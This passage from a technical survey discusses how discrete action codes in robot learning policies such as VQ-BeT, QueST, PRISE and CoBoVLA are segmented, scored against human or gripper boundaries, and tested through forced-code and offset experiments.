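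Codes can also change in the middle of a movement. During a long reach, the arm speeds up, travels steadily and slows down. If the actions are displacements, these phases have different step sizes and may get different codes. If the actions are absolute poses, each window covers different positions, so even a steady reach can produce a sequence of codes such as 11, 4, 9, 2.

Sliding the window by one step can also change the code while the movement continues, if the encoder's output lies close to the boundary between two codes. With several codes per chunk, at least one changes at almost every step. The overlap rates of the three test tokenizers in *ActionCodec* mean that about 5 to 12 of a chunk's 16 codes change at each step. A researcher therefore can't count every change as a segment boundary and has to set a threshold, such as 12 changed codes out of 16, using demonstrations that are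 not part of the test.

A high overlap rate isn't evidence of good boundaries. To raise it, ActionCodec pulls neighbouring chunks together, even if the motion changes between them. A tokenizer that always gave the same code would have 100% overlap and no boundaries.

With sliding windows, codes can also change well before the robot's motion does. For example, a 32-step QueST chunk can include the start of a grasp 31 steps before the grasp begins. Assigning each chunk's codes to its middle step reduces this problem, but the researcher should choose this rule before scoring.

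### Precision, recall and F1

A code change matches a true change if the two are within a set number of steps, called the tolerance. Precision is the share of code changes that have a match, and recall is the share of true changes that have one. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, if the movement in a 60-step demonstration changes at steps 17 and 41, a tokenizer might cut the demonstration into chunks of 5 steps and give each chunk a different code from the one before. The code then changes at all 11 internal edges, which fall every 5 steps from 5 to 55. With a tolerance of 3 steps, the edge at 15 matches the change at 17, and the edge at 40 matches the one at 41. Recall is 100% (2/2), precision is 18% (2/11), and F1 is 0.31.

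Each true change may match only one code change. Otherwise the code change at 20 would also match the true change at 17, and precision would rise to 27% because the tokenizer put two boundaries where there should be one.

We can learn nothing about this tokenizer from its perfect recall. Every step between the first and last edges is within two steps of an edge, so recall would be 100% wherever in that range the true changes fell. A tokenizer that changed its code at every step would also have perfect recall.

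A fair baseline therefore uses the same number of boundaries, evenly spaced. In this example the code changes are already evenly spaced, so the baseline also scores 0.31 and the code changes do no better. More generally, if the boundaries are L steps apart and the tolerance is w steps, a true change at a random step has a match with probability (2w + 1)/L, up to a maximum of 1. With a tolerance of 3, the probability is 100% for boundaries 5 steps apart, 50% for 14 and 20% for 35.

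One demonstration is not enough for this comparison. Cutting the example into three equal parts puts boundaries at 20 and 40, which match both true changes and give an F1 of 1 without using any information about the movement. Demonstrations of the same task often have similar timing, so boundaries based on time alone can score well. Another useful baseline places boundaries at the task's average change times, expressed as fractions of each demonstration's length.

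People may disagree by several steps about when a reach ends. Scoring one annotator's boundaries against another's, with the same tolerance used for the codes, gives a practical upper limit on the score to expect from the codes. A simulator can supply exact times for contact events, but these miss changes in motion without contact, such as when an empty gripper stops moving forward and starts to descend.

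### Merging repeated codes

The simplest way to get units of variable length is to treat a run of the same code as one unit. Suppose the 12 chunks in the example have the codes

A A A B B C B B D D D D.

Merging the repeats leaves boundaries at 15, 25, 30 and 40. Recall is still 100%, precision rises to 50% and F1 to 0.67. The single C causes both false boundaries. Ignoring one-chunk runs would remove them and raise F1 to 1, but it could also delete a real gripper closure, which may last only one chunk.

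Merging runs of the same code also joins two separate pushes if one follows the other in the same direction. It depends on codes repeating during a movement, which is less likely with absolute poses. For VQ-BeT, a researcher can try merging runs of the same primary code and ignoring the secondary codes. If primary codes describe coarse movements, their changes should match the annotators' boundaries better than changes in the full combination of primary and secondary codes.

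### PRISE merges frequent pairs

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *PRISE*, use byte-pair encoding, the method that many language models use to build a vocabulary out of frequent strings of characters. Their method has four steps:

1. A quantizer gives every time step one of 10 codes, based on the action and an embedding of the recent observations. Training rewards codes that help to predict the next embedding and from which, together with the current embedding, a decoder can recover the action.
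2. Byte-pair encoding finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring codes in the demonstrations and replaces it with a new token. It repeats this, merging tokens as well as codes, until the vocabulary has 200 entries.
3. A policy learns to predict tokens. Its target at each time step is the longest token that matches the codes from that step onwards.
4. When the robot runs, it goes through the codes of the chosen token one at a time, and the decoder turns each into an action using the current observation. The policy then chooses the next token.

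In the code sequence 3 7 1 5 3 7 1 4 3 7, the pair (3, 7) occurs three times, more than any other, so it becomes token X. The sequence is now X 1 5 X 1 4 X. The most frequent pair is then (X, 1), which becomes token Y. The result is Y 5 Y 4 X, where Y lasts three steps and X lasts two.

Zheng and colleagues call the tokens skills and suggest that one might, for example, lower the arm to the table. But byte-pair encoding merges codes that frequently occur together, whether or not the movement changes between them. In pick-up tasks, a descent usually ends with the gripper closing, so the codes on either side of that change form a frequent pair. Byte-pair encoding may merge them into one token, even though an annotator would put a boundary between them. It can also split a single reach where a frequent sequence of codes ends.

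PRISE's training target at each time step is the longest match starting there, so the targets overlap and don't divide a demonstration into segments. In the example, the target at the first step is Y, which covers three steps, but the target at the second step is code 7. To test the boundaries, a researcher would have to tokenize each demonstration in a single pass, jumping to the end of each token before choosing the next.

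### What the gains from merging show

The evidence for PRISE's tokens is task success. Zheng and colleagues gave the policy five demonstrations of each new task, with and without merging:

| | Codes only | Merged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 8 new tasks | 43.5% ± 0.6 | 52.7% ± 0.9 |
| MetaWorld, 5 new tasks | 60.1% ± 1.5 | 66.8% ± 1.8 |

The comparison is good evidence that merging helps, because both versions use the same underlying codes. Merging raised success on seven of the eight LIBERO tasks but lowered it from 45.0% to 28.3% on the other, which involves putting two mugs on two plates.

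However, the tokens could produce this gain without being skills. Zheng and colleagues point out that longer tokens let the policy make fewer decisions, which gives errors fewer chances to build up. Cutting the code sequences at random into pieces of the same average length might bring some of the same benefit, but they didn't test this. They also didn't compare the tokens with marked segments or ask people to name the tokens. When they used 40 or 50 codes instead of 10, the tokens became shorter and the advantage of merging shrank, which fits both explanations.

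Mete and colleagues object that byte-pair encoding suits text but works poorly when the vocabulary keeps changing, which they expect to happen when a robot meets new tasks. A new task may contain sequences of codes that never occurred in training, for example in the transition between two familiar tasks. They believe this is why PRISE has to retrain its decoder for new tasks.

This concern is plausible, and Zheng and colleagues warn that long tokens can fit the training demonstrations too closely and never be used again. But PRISE keeps its 10 original codes in the vocabulary, so it can still tokenize any unfamiliar run with short tokens, though it would lose abstraction.

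Mete and colleagues support their case with QueST's higher success rate on new LIBERO tasks, 68.8% against 52.7% for PRISE. However, they took the PRISE figure from the PRISE paper, and the two policies differ in much more than byte-pair encoding. A more direct test would compare the average length of PRISE's tokens on familiar and new tasks. If it fell from six steps to two, the vocabulary would have transferred poorly.

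Shirai and colleagues raise a different problem with FAST, which applies byte-pair encoding to frequency coefficients. The boundaries between its tokens are "not necessarily physically meaningful", because several token sequences can decode to the same motion. Their method, TOAST, builds a vocabulary that allows these alternative sequences and picks randomly among up to 64 of them during training. This raised the success rate from 36.0% to 42.8% with one-sixteenth of the LIBERO data, but the difference was only half a percentage point with all the data.

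A policy evidently doesn't need fixed token boundaries, and may learn better from varied ones when data are scarce. But this is only indirect evidence about PRISE, because TOAST's tokens group neighbouring frequencies, while PRISE's group neighbouring moments in time.

### CoBoVLA learns boundaries and codes together

*CoBoVLA* describes a policy whose action codes each represent a segment of 6 to 192 steps. The method alternates between choosing segment boundaries and training the codebook, using all 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations.

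The tokenizer resamples each segment's actions to 16 steps, so that segments of any length have the same format, and adds the logarithm of the segment's duration. An encoder turns this into a vector, and two residual quantization layers with 32 codes each round the vector to one of 1,024 code combinations. The decoder reconstructs the 16 steps, and the tokenizer resamples them to the original length.

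The boundaries follow from the principle of minimum description length, which prefers whichever segmentation takes the least information to write down. The cost of a segmentation is

Σⱼ [ −log p(xⱼ | cⱼ) + log 32 + log 187 − log p(cⱼ⁽¹⁾ | cⱼ₋₁⁽¹⁾) ],

where xⱼ is the movement in segment j, cⱼ is its code combination and cⱼ⁽¹⁾ is its first-layer code. The terms are the reconstruction error, the cost of naming the second-layer code, the cost of stating which of the 187 permitted lengths the segment has, and the cost of the first-layer code. This last cost is low if the code often follows the previous one in demonstrations of the same task.

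With natural logarithms, log 32 + log 187 ≈ 8.7, so every extra segment adds at least 8.7 to the total. Suppose cutting a 40-step segment in two lowers its reconstruction loss from 60 to 42. If the new first-layer code adds 2, the cut saves 18 and adds 8.7 + 2 = 10.7, so it is worthwhile. If the loss fell only to 52, the cut would save 8, less than the 10.7 it adds, and the segment would stay whole.

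Training starts from fixed windows of 16 steps. In each of eight rounds, dynamic programming (an exact search) finds the best segmentation under the current codebook, and the tokenizer then trains on the new segments for 3,000 steps.

Instructions have a separate codebook of "step codes", also with 32 entries. A text encoder represents each task with six step codes. It was trained on 27,222 paraphrases of 231 instructions so that the codes of one paraphrase predict those of another with the same meaning. A planner takes the step codes, the camera images and the robot's state, and predicts action codes for the current segment and the next two. A third network, the actor, turns the action codes, images and state into motor commands. It does not receive the instruction.

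### Two meanings of "interpretable"

The paper calls these codes interpretable partly because they help trace failures. In a test with 4,092 reworded instructions, the policy succeeded in 81.1% of episodes. The text encoder produced the expected step codes in 84.5% of all episodes, and the policy succeeded in 91.0% of those and 27.2% of the rest. In 181 episodes, the encoder produced the step codes of a different task. The policy failed in all 181, and in 175 of them the planner's action codes were closest to the demonstrations of the wrong task.

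This is a useful way to find misunderstood instructions, but it concerns the language codes. Even for those codes, the names fit less well than the paper's examples suggest. *CoBoVLA* says the fourth of the six codes represents the object, with 27 for the bowl and 17 for the wine bottle. But its full list also has 27 in that position for opening the middle drawer and turning on the stove, neither of which involves a bowl.

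The other meaning is that people can read the action codes as movements. In the dictionary of first-layer codes, action code 27 (unrelated to the step code) closes the gripper in 91% of its segments, and codes 10 and 30 open it. Code 25 moves the open gripper forward, code 7 lowers it, and code 0 lifts the closed gripper. In the paper's interpretation, a typical plan consists of approach, descent, grasp, lift, carry and place.

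These names describe each code's average movement, and many of them overlap. Four codes lower an open gripper and four others lower a closed one. Eight codes, which cover 28% of the segments, have only a "small" average movement. The arm may hardly move in those segments, or movements in opposite directions may cancel out. The dictionary doesn't give the spread of movements, which would distinguish the two.

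Code 27 also shows that naming a code doesn't establish where a motion begins or ends. Its segments last 12 steps on average, and the gripper moves down as well as closing, so they may well combine the end of a descent with the start of a grasp.

### How well CoBoVLA's boundaries match the gripper

The paper checks its boundaries against the moments when the gripper opens or closes, with a tolerance of three steps. It reports recall for three starting window lengths but no evenly spaced baseline. The last column here estimates one as 7 divided by the median segment length:

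| Starting windows | Median segment after training | Gripper changes near a boundary | Expected from even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 13 steps | 87% | 54% |
| 32 steps | 16 steps | 72% | 44% |
| 64 steps | 38 steps | 26% | 18% |

All three do better than even spacing, so the boundaries follow the gripper to some extent. According to the paper's supplement, the method achieves this "without ever seeing gripper events". The method has no rule for cutting at these events, but the gripper command is one of the seven numbers in every action, so a cut near a gripper change directly lowers the reconstruction error.

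Precision is also missing, but we can estimate it roughly. With 16-step starting windows, a typical demonstration has nine codes after merging repeats, which gives eight boundaries. Cutting only at gripper changes typically gives three segments, or two boundaries. If 87% of gripper boundaries have a matching code boundary, precision is about 22% and F1 about 0.35. The unmatched code boundaries aren't necessarily wrong, since many real changes in motion don't involve the gripper. Gripper events alone don't show whether these boundaries mark a turn from descending to carrying or split one reach in two.

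The paper also states that the data determine the length of the segments, because all three starting lengths move towards the same value. After eight rounds, though, the median lengths were still 13, 16 and 38 steps. Longer training might bring them together, but in these results the designer's choice of starting length still affects where the boundaries fall, much as chunk length does in VQ-BeT.

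The paper's main comparison is with a codebook of the same size that cuts only at gripper changes:

| | Cuts at gripper changes | CoBoVLA, 16-step start | CoBoVLA, 64-step start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes per demonstration (median) | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Reconstruction error for motion | 0.355 | 0.188 | 0.328 |
| Runs of three codes that recur in another task | 35% | 74% | 61% |
| Demonstrations whose task the codes identify | 73% | 62% | 59% |

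The version with a 16-step start halves the reconstruction error but uses three times as many codes. With a 64-step start, which gives the same median number of codes as the gripper cuts, the error is only 8% lower. So most of the improvement seems to come from having more segments rather than better-placed boundaries.

The figures for reuse have a similar problem. A run of three codes makes up all of a three-code demonstration, so it recurs only if another task has the same complete sequence, but it covers only about a third of a nine-code demonstration. The 64-step version is again the fairer comparison, and its runs still recur much more often than those from gripper cuts (61% against 35%). This is the best sign in these results that the learned segments are reusable. However, the same codes identify the task less often, and vague codes would also recur in many tasks.

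None of these tests compares the code boundaries with changes that people marked. Fifty held-out demonstrations would supply about 400 code boundaries, or about eight each, enough to compare CoBoVLA with gripper cuts, evenly spaced cuts and cuts wherever the hand slows down. The paper divides a pick-and-place plan into six phases, with five changes between them. If annotators marked exactly those five and CoBoVLA found them all, three of the eight boundaries in a typical demonstration would still be extra, and F1 would be 0.77.

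## Testing whether the policy acts through its codes

Names and boundaries describe how the tokenizer divides up demonstrations. The tokenizer finishes training before the policy exists, so its codebook describes the data. The policy then learns when to choose each code.

Two policies can therefore share a codebook and behave very differently. In *CAP*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained four policies for each of eight tokenizer designs. The four used the same frozen tokenizer, demonstrations and main network, and differed only in the last step, which turns the network's output into code probabilities. With one tokenizer, the four policies succeeded in 39.3, 53.0, 93.0 and 92.0% of trials on three RoboTwin tasks. Any name for a code in that codebook would apply equally to the worst and best policies.

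The cheapest tests of a policy only record what it does, while the stronger ones interfere with it.

### Comparing codes in demonstrations and rollouts

A researcher can start by logging the codes that the policy chooses during rollouts. If pᵢ is a code's share of the demonstrations and qᵢ its share of the rollouts, the total variation distance between the two is

½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

If three codes have shares of 60, 10 and 30% in the demonstrations and 80, 5 and 15% in the rollouts, the distance between the two distributions is 20%, so one in five code choices in the rollouts would have to change for the shares to match. The distance between two random halves of the demonstrations shows how much of this could be sampling noise.

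A large distance can have several causes. A robot stuck against a drawer may repeat one code for hundreds of steps, so it helps to look at successful rollouts separately. The sampling rule can also contribute. QueST draws each code from only the five most probable ones, so a code that always ranks sixth, with a probability of 5%, would never occur in rollouts, even if the policy had learned the demonstrators' proportions perfectly.

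It also helps to give the policy observations from held-out demonstrations. If its codes match the demonstrators' on these observations but not in rollouts, it has probably drifted during the rollouts into situations the demonstrators never reached.

A small distance is weak evidence that the policy uses its codes sensibly. A policy that drew codes at random in the right proportions, without using the camera, would have a distance near zero but would probably never finish a task.

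### Finding what changes the choice

A researcher can find out what the policy's choice of code depends on by changing only one part of the observation and comparing the code probabilities before and after. While the robot is reaching for a cup, moving the cup by 5 cm should change the probabilities, but repainting the wall shouldn't. The probabilities are more informative than the top choice alone, because a code can drop from 90% to 55% and still rank first.

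Past observations should be tested in the same way. VQ-BeT's transformer receives the last ten observations in the kitchen and the last six on the physical robot. A policy could use them to continue the arm's existing motion and make little use of information about the objects. To check this, the researcher can keep the current observation and replace the earlier ones with those from another demonstration that passes through nearly the same pose. Changing the instruction or goal while keeping the scene the same shows whether the codes depend on the task.

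For VQ-BeT, the researcher should record the offset as well as the codes, since both depend on the observation. If the cup moves by 2 cm, the policy may choose the same codes and respond to the move only by changing the offset.

### Forcing a code in a fixed scene

The tests so far don't show that a code causes the movement that follows it. A forced-code test does:

1. Save the simulator's state just before the policy chooses.
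2. Let the policy compute all its outputs, then overwrite the chosen codes with the ones under test.
3. Execute the resulting actions and measure how the gripper moves.
4. Restore the state and repeat with other codes, then do the same from other states.

Forcing the policy to use a chosen code keeps everything the policy adds to the decoded commands, whereas replaying those commands bypasses the policy. Suppose ten codes decode to ten directions. If the gripper follows each one from most states, the codes control the direction, but if it does much the same thing whichever code the researcher forces, something else controls it.

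The effect of forcing a code depends on how long the intervention lasts. In BlockPush, a VQ-BeT code combination covers one short step, and the policy can correct the result on the next, so holding the forced combination for ten steps gives a clearer effect. With QueST, forced codes affect behavior only through the eight actions that are executed.

When a policy predicts codes one after another, as QueST does, a researcher who forces one code must also decide whether to let the policy choose the later codes again. Suppose the researcher forces the third of eight codes. Keeping the policy's original choices for the other seven isolates the effect of that code on the decoded movement. Letting the policy choose the last five again shows how it responds to the forced code, and it may well choose codes that undo the change. Researchers should specify which of these two effects they measured.

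### Replacing codes with near or random ones

Forcing a code tests its effect only at single moments. To measure what the codes contribute to a whole task, the researcher can replace every code combination the policy chooses during a rollout. One set of rollouts substitutes the combination whose decoded motion is most similar to that of the original choice, and another substitutes a random combination that occurs in the data.

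| Nearest replacement | Random replacement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little change in success | Robot fails | The kind of movement matters, but the exact code doesn't |
| Robot fails | Robot fails | The task needs the precision of the exact code |
| Little change in success | Little change in success | The movement comes mainly from outside the codes |

The researcher should measure similarity on decoded motions, because in a residual codebook two nearly identical movements may share no codes. The researcher should also report the distance to the nearest alternative. If it is 3 cm away, a failure may only show that the codebook is sparse.

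A useful control is a third set of rollouts that keeps the policy's codes and adds random noise directly to the actions, with the same average size as the changes random codes cause. If the noise causes as many failures as random codes do, the failures with random codes show only that the task can't tolerate disturbances of that size.

Chen and colleagues ran a version of the replacement test that needs no robot. They substituted every possible code at one position, kept the other seven correct, and measured how much the decoded actions changed. This shows the effect of each possible mistake only on the decoder's output.

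### How much a near miss costs

They needed those costs because policies normally treat codes as unrelated labels. Training then penalizes a wrong code that decodes to a movement 1 mm from the correct one as much as a code that sends the arm in the opposite direction.

CAP, short for codebook-aligned prediction, scores codes by their position in the tokenizer's latent space. A linear layer turns the policy network's output into a vector u of the same length as the code vectors, and the probability of code k is

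p(k) = exp(−τ‖u − v_k‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−τ‖u − vⱼ‖²),

where v_k is the vector for code k and τ is a learned scale. For FSQ, v_k is the vector that the decoder receives for that grid point. Suppose three codes lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a number line, u is 0.2 and τ is 1. The codes then get probabilities of about 65%, 35% and practically zero. If the policy picks the wrong code, it will almost certainly be the neighbour.

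Chen and colleagues encoded each chunk of eight actions as eight codes, with 128 possible codes at each position or layer. The table compares ordinary scoring with CAP for three of their tokenizers on RoboMimic. They measured accuracy on held-out demonstrations, giving the policy the correct preceding codes.

| Tokenizer | Correct codes, ordinary | Correct codes, CAP | Success, ordinary | Success, CAP |
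|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector quantization, a codebook per position | 35.7% | 40.7% | 78.8% | 91.7% |
| FSQ, the same codes at every position | 32.2% | 32.5% | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Residual quantization, a codebook per layer | 23.3% | 23.3% | 74.4% | 80.6% |

Success rose by 6 to 13 points, even where accuracy hardly changed. The accuracies are also surprisingly low. The best policy in the table completed nine tasks out of ten but chose the demonstrator's code only two times in five. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight codes right in fewer than one chunk in a thousand.

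The likely reason is that many wrong codes decode to nearly the right action. To test this, Chen and colleagues made the policies finish sequences using only wrong codes, then measured how far the decoded actions were from the demonstrator's. For six of the eight tokenizers, the CAP policies' wrong codes decoded to actions closer to the demonstrator's than the ordinary policies' wrong codes did. The distances were similar for the other two, which are both residual tokenizers that reuse one codebook in every layer.

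A policy may use several similar codes interchangeably. Suppose the demonstrator's chunk has code 11 and the policy chooses code 14. This counts as an error when measuring accuracy, although both codes may lower the open gripper by about 5 cm. Researchers who name the codes should therefore also report how often the policy's code has the same name as the demonstrator's, and how far apart the two decoded movements are.

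This works only if nearby code vectors decode to similar movements. When Chen and colleagues shuffled which vector belonged to which code, success fell from 91.7% to 50.1% for the vector-quantized tokenizer in the table, and from 88.4% to 1.6% for an FSQ tokenizer with a separate mapping at each position. The set of vectors stayed the same, so success fell because neighbouring vectors now belonged to codes for unlike movements.

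But near misses don't account for the whole gain. In another experiment, the policy kept its ordinary scoring but learned from soft labels, which gave partial credit to codes that decode close to the right action. Judging by the reported averages, this added about 3.5 points for tokenizers that share codes across positions or layers and subtracted about 1.4 points for those that don't. CAP added about 7 and 9 points for the same two groups, respectively. Chen and colleagues found that CAP also improves what the main network learns. When they froze a network trained with CAP and fitted an ordinary output layer to it, the score dropped by only 1.5 to 3.2 points on average.

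CAP's benefit also depends on the tokenizer. With the code vectors frozen, the benefit averaged 19.6 points for tokenizers that quantize several vectors side by side, but only 2.4 for residual ones. VQ-BeT and VQ-VLA are residual, so their wrong codes may not be equally harmless.

### VQ-BeT's offset head

In VQ-BeT, the command that the robot executes is

â = ψ(z₁ + z₂) + ζ(o),

where ψ(z₁ + z₂) is the decoded movement and ζ(o) is the offset.

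If the codes decode to a movement of 4 cm to the right and the offset is 3 cm to the left, the gripper moves 1 cm to the right. The name "move right" still fits, but the movement shown in the dictionary is four times as long as the real one. With an offset of 5 cm to the left, the gripper would move 1 cm to the left and the name would be wrong.

One such case isn't enough to judge the code, because the offset may be the same every time or depend on the scene. If the offset is always 3 cm to the left when the policy chooses this code, the code reliably means 1 cm to the right, and the researcher only needs to correct its entry in the dictionary. If the offset is 3 cm to the left in half the scenes and 3 cm to the right in the other half, the gripper moves by 1 cm or 7 cm. The average offset is then zero, which makes the dictionary entry look accurate even though the code hardly determines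 how far the gripper moves. A researcher should therefore report both the average offset for each code and how much it varies.

Training gives the offset more to do than repair rounding errors. The offset loss, as Lee and colleagues write it, is

‖a − (ψ(ẑ) + ζ(o))‖₁,

where a is the demonstrated action and ẑ is the sum of the vectors for the codes that the policy itself predicts. If the policy predicts the wrong codes, the loss rewards an offset that makes up for the mistake. The older Behavior Transformer trains only the offset that belongs to the correct centre, so its offsets learn to restore detail but not to rescue a wrong choice.

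It also matters whether the offset depends on the chosen code. In the Behavior Transformer it does, while the equations for VQ-BeT give the offset as a function of the observation alone. Suppose the demonstrator moved 1 cm to the right, code A decodes to 4 cm right, and code B to 2 cm left:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded movement | 4 cm right | 2 cm left |
| Result with one offset for the scene (3 cm left) | 1 cm right | 5 cm left |
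| Result with an offset for each code (3 cm left, 3 cm right) | 1 cm right | 1 cm right |

With a single offset, swapping A for B changes the command by 6 cm, exactly the difference between the decoded movements, even though the offset can make both codes' names wrong. With separate offsets, the swap may not change the command, in which case the policy acts through its offsets. Software implementations don't always match a paper's equations, so anyone testing VQ-BeT should check which version they have, which a forced-code test shows directly.

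### What happens without the offset

The last test removes the corrective offset. Lee and colleagues ran this ablation, among others, on the kitchen, Ant and driving tasks, and concluded that the offset is "quite important" for VQ-BeT. They think this shows how much these tasks depend on reproducing actions in full detail.

A drop in success after removing the offset is consistent with two very different policies, because both would fail to grasp a handle without it. In one, the codes move the gripper to within a centimetre of the handle, and the offset supplies the last few millimetres. In the other, the offset largely determines where the gripper goes.

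The size of the drop in performance without offsets gives limited evidence of how much the codes contribute. The Behavior Transformer and STAR both kept more than half of their performance without offsets, so their codes evidently account for much of it. For VQ-BeT, a more informative experiment would also test the reverse case, keeping the offset and replacing the codes with random ones. If success fell far more with random codes than with no offset, the codes would be the main source of the movement.

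Setting the offset to zero in a trained policy shows what that policy depends on. Retraining the policy without an offset shows whether the codes could have been enough, since a decoder and codebook chosen for use without one might be more precise.

Mete and colleagues criticize VQ-BeT for relying heavily on its offset and point out that QueST succeeds using only its decoder's output. They argue that this reliance explains why VQ-BeT struggles with new tasks, because a head that predicts continuous corrections needs examples from many situations, and five demonstrations don't provide them. On the familiar tasks of LIBERO-90, VQ-BeT was 8 points behind QueST. On the eight new tasks that every method attempted, their task-by-task results average about 42% for VQ-BeT and 67% for QueST, a gap of 25 points. Retraining VQ-BeT's decoder on the new tasks didn't help.

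The widening gap is consistent with their explanation, but the two policies differ in many other ways. For example, VQ-BeT compresses each chunk into one latent vector, which Mete and colleagues also blame for its weaker transfer. Comparing the action error on held-out demonstrations before and after adding the offset could show how much the offset contributes to the problem. If the offset halved the error on familiar tasks but left it unchanged on new ones, that would be good evidence for the criticism.

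### The kitchen policy with 65,536 combinations

The strongest hint that VQ-BeT can work without predicting codes accurately comes from the largest codebook Lee and colleagues tried. When they used 256 codes per layer instead of 16, the policy became far worse at predicting the correct code combination on the goal-conditioned kitchen task, but completed goals fell only from 3.78 to 3.61, about 4.5%.

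The wording of the accuracy result is ambiguous. The paper describes accuracy on combinations as having "decreased by only ×0.08 of its original accuracy rate", while accuracy on primary codes "retained ×0.8". The first phrase could mean that accuracy fell by 8%, to 0.92 of the original rate, or that it fell to 0.08 of that rate.

The second reading is much more plausible. A combination is correct only if both its codes are, so

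accuracy on combinations = accuracy on primary codes × accuracy on secondary codes when the primary code is correct.

If the first factor fell to 0.8 of its old value and the product fell to 0.92, the second factor must have risen by 15%, even though the policy had 16 times as many secondary codes to choose from. If the product fell to 0.08, the second factor fell to a tenth of its old value, which is unsurprising because random guessing would have become 16 times less accurate. The paper also calls the contrast between the two accuracies a "large difference", which fits 0.08 and 0.8. It gives only these ratios, not the accuracies themselves.

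Lee and colleagues suspect that the policy relies mostly on its primary codes, and the codebook size and loss weights offer some support for this. The enlarged first layer has 256 codes, as many as the original codebook had combinations, so the primary code alone could describe an action about as finely as both original codes together. In the kitchen, the training loss also weights mistakes on secondary codes only a tenth as heavily as mistakes on primary ones.

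Another possible explanation is that the offset compensates for wrong codes. It is trained to correct errors in the policy's own codes, so it has more to correct when those codes are less accurate. A third is that many of the wrong codes are near misses. With 256 secondary codes, many are likely to decode to almost the same action, so choosing the wrong one may make little difference. The policy's reliance on primary codes can't explain why its extra mistakes on those codes did so little harm, so either the offset or near misses would have to limit the damage.

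All three may be true at once, and the completed goals can't separate them. One could collect the steps where the primary code is right and the secondary code is wrong, then measure the error before and after the offset:

- If the error is already small before the offset, the secondary mistakes are near misses, or the primary code determines most of the action.
- If it is large before the offset and small afterwards, the offset compensates.

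Replacing the predicted secondary code with a random one would distinguish between the two possibilities in the first case. If the decoded action barely changed, the primary code would be what mostly determines it.

Until someone makes these measurements, the kitchen result is good evidence that the policy doesn't need the exact combination, but much weaker evidence that the robot acts through its primary codes.

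### When the observation leaves little to choose

Codes may also matter less than expected because the situation already determines what the robot should do. Datres and colleagues include an extreme case, a policy with a residual codebook but no network to choose the codes. When the robot runs, the policy draws a code for each layer uniformly at random and gives the sum of their vectors to a decoder, along with the current observation.

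In the policy of Datres and colleagues, every code is equally likely at every moment, so we can't tell from the codebook when the robot will reach or grasp. The decoder can compute a suitable movement from the observation, and the code only selects one of the suitable options. VQ-BeT would make random movements if it drew its codes this way, because its decoder doesn't receive the observation.

Their theory sets a minimum on the information such codes must carry. To reproduce the demonstrator's choice between distinct options without error, a policy's latent variable must carry at least the information about that choice that the observation doesn't already reveal. Two equally common options require 1 bit, and sixteen require 4 bits. If the observation leaves only one option, the requirement is zero.

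They estimated this quantity for chunks of 30 actions and got 0.76 bits for the surgical robot's tissue grasping, but only 0.15 bits for the kitchen and 0.02 bits for LIBERO. A VQ-BeT combination of codes in the kitchen can carry up to 8 bits, so most of what it conveys about the movement must be either predictable from the observation or fine detail. Very little of it can be a choice between different strategies.

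This fits their results for policies. On the simulated benchmarks, a regression policy without a latent variable remained competitive. On the tissue task, one policy with a continuous latent variable learned only one of the two ways to grasp but still succeeded 85% of the time. A policy can score well even when its latent variable selects nothing, so success rates alone can't show that a robot acts through its codes.

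For any decoder that sees the scene, a researcher can measure the codes' influence by decoding many codes for each observation and calculating

share due to codes = E_o[Var_c ψ(c, o)] / Var ψ(c, o).

The numerator is the variance of the movement across codes with the observation held fixed, averaged over observations, and the denominator is the movement's total variance. If these are 1 cm² and 10 cm², the codes account for 10% of the variance. A low share leaves little for a code's name to describe, though it isn't a defect in a task with only one sensible movement.

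### What a successful forced-code test proves

Suppose that in 20 saved scenes, forcing code 11 closes the gripper and forcing code 4 opens it, with everything else unchanged. This result would show that the choice between these codes controls the gripper in those scenes. We couldn't conclude this from a plot of decoded movements, because an offset might override those movements, or from a match between codes and labels in the demonstrations.

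The result of forcing a code in one scene may not hold in others. Forcing a code can also put the policy in a situation it might never have reached on its own, such as having the gripper closed in mid-air. The immediate movement is still informative, but the robot's later behavior may reflect the unfamiliar situation more than the code's role.

The test also can't show why the policy chooses code 11. The policy might choose it because the camera shows a cup between the fingers, or because the arm has stopped descending, which nearly always happened just before a grasp in the demonstrations. Either way, forcing the code would give the same results, and the policy might succeed in every ordinary trial.

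To test whether the policy chooses code 11 because of the cup or because of the arm's motion, the researcher can remove the cup just before the policy chooses a code, while leaving the arm's motion unchanged. If the policy still chooses code 11, the code closes the gripper, but "grasp the cup" is the wrong name for how the policy uses it.
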